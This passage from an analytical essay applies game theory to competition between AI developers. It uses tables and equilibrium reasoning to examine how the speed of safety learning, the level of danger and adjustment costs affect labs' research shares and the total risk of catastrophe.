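| Speed of safety learning | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share chosen | Total risk |
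|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The laboratories go faster when learning is either slower or quicker than in the baseline. Delay reduces the hazard little in either case, because slow learners gain little from another month and quick learners have already removed most of the hazard. The gain from speed therefore first falls and then rises as learning improves, so Topkis's theorem gives no prediction over the whole range. Total risk still falls throughout the table, because the direct effect of better learning outweighs any increase in speed. In the two-developer game, by contrast, behaviour moves in one direction but total risk does not.

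In Gan's model, too, speed is a strategic complement only in some cases. Near an equilibrium in which N laboratories choose the same research share, a slowdown by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down only if Π/B exceeds N(N − 2). For three laboratories this threshold is 3, which is exactly the value of Π/B that Gan uses, so a small slowdown by one has almost no effect on the others. But if one slows down a lot, cutting its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is only 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

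### What a sound result has to state

The effect of greater danger depends on what stays fixed. Suppose p rises from 0.30 to 0.35. If L stays at 1, racing stops being an equilibrium. But a technology may become more dangerous because it is more powerful, and that power may also bring a larger prize. If the prize doubles, L falls to 0.5. Racing then remains an equilibrium up to p = 0.5, and total risk at p = 0.35 can be 58 per cent.

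The time that players have to respond matters too. *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker who finds it costly to adjust quickly responds more in the long run than in the short run. In the two-developer game, a developer facing a racing rival at p = 0.35 would gain only 0.016 by holding back. If it would lose 0.02 by stopping immediately, perhaps because it would have to break contracts, it would keep racing for now. Total risk would then rise to 58 per cent before eventually falling to zero.

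The claim must also give all the equilibria before and after the change. For L = 1, these are the possible levels of total risk:

| Change in danger | Total risk before | Total risk after | Direction in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.24 | 36% | 42% | Rises |
| 0.24 to 0.30 | 42% | 0, 40% or 51% | Undetermined |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 0, 40% or 51% | 0 | Falls or stays at 0 |
| 0.24 to 0.35 | 42% | 0 | Falls |

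Three of these comparisons need no theory of how players choose between equilibria, but the change from 0.24 to 0.30 does. Total risk rises by 9 percentage points if the developers keep racing, and falls by 42 if they follow risk dominance. A modeller who reports either number is therefore also making a claim about which equilibrium the developers will choose, and needs evidence for it, such as how they have behaved before or what each can see of the other.

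Without such evidence, a modeller can still report limits that hold in every equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Koh do with their ceiling on risk. Total risk is at most 51 per cent at p = 0.30 and at most 54 per cent at p = 0.32. The higher limit does not mean that risk has risen, because the developers may be holding back at both levels of danger.
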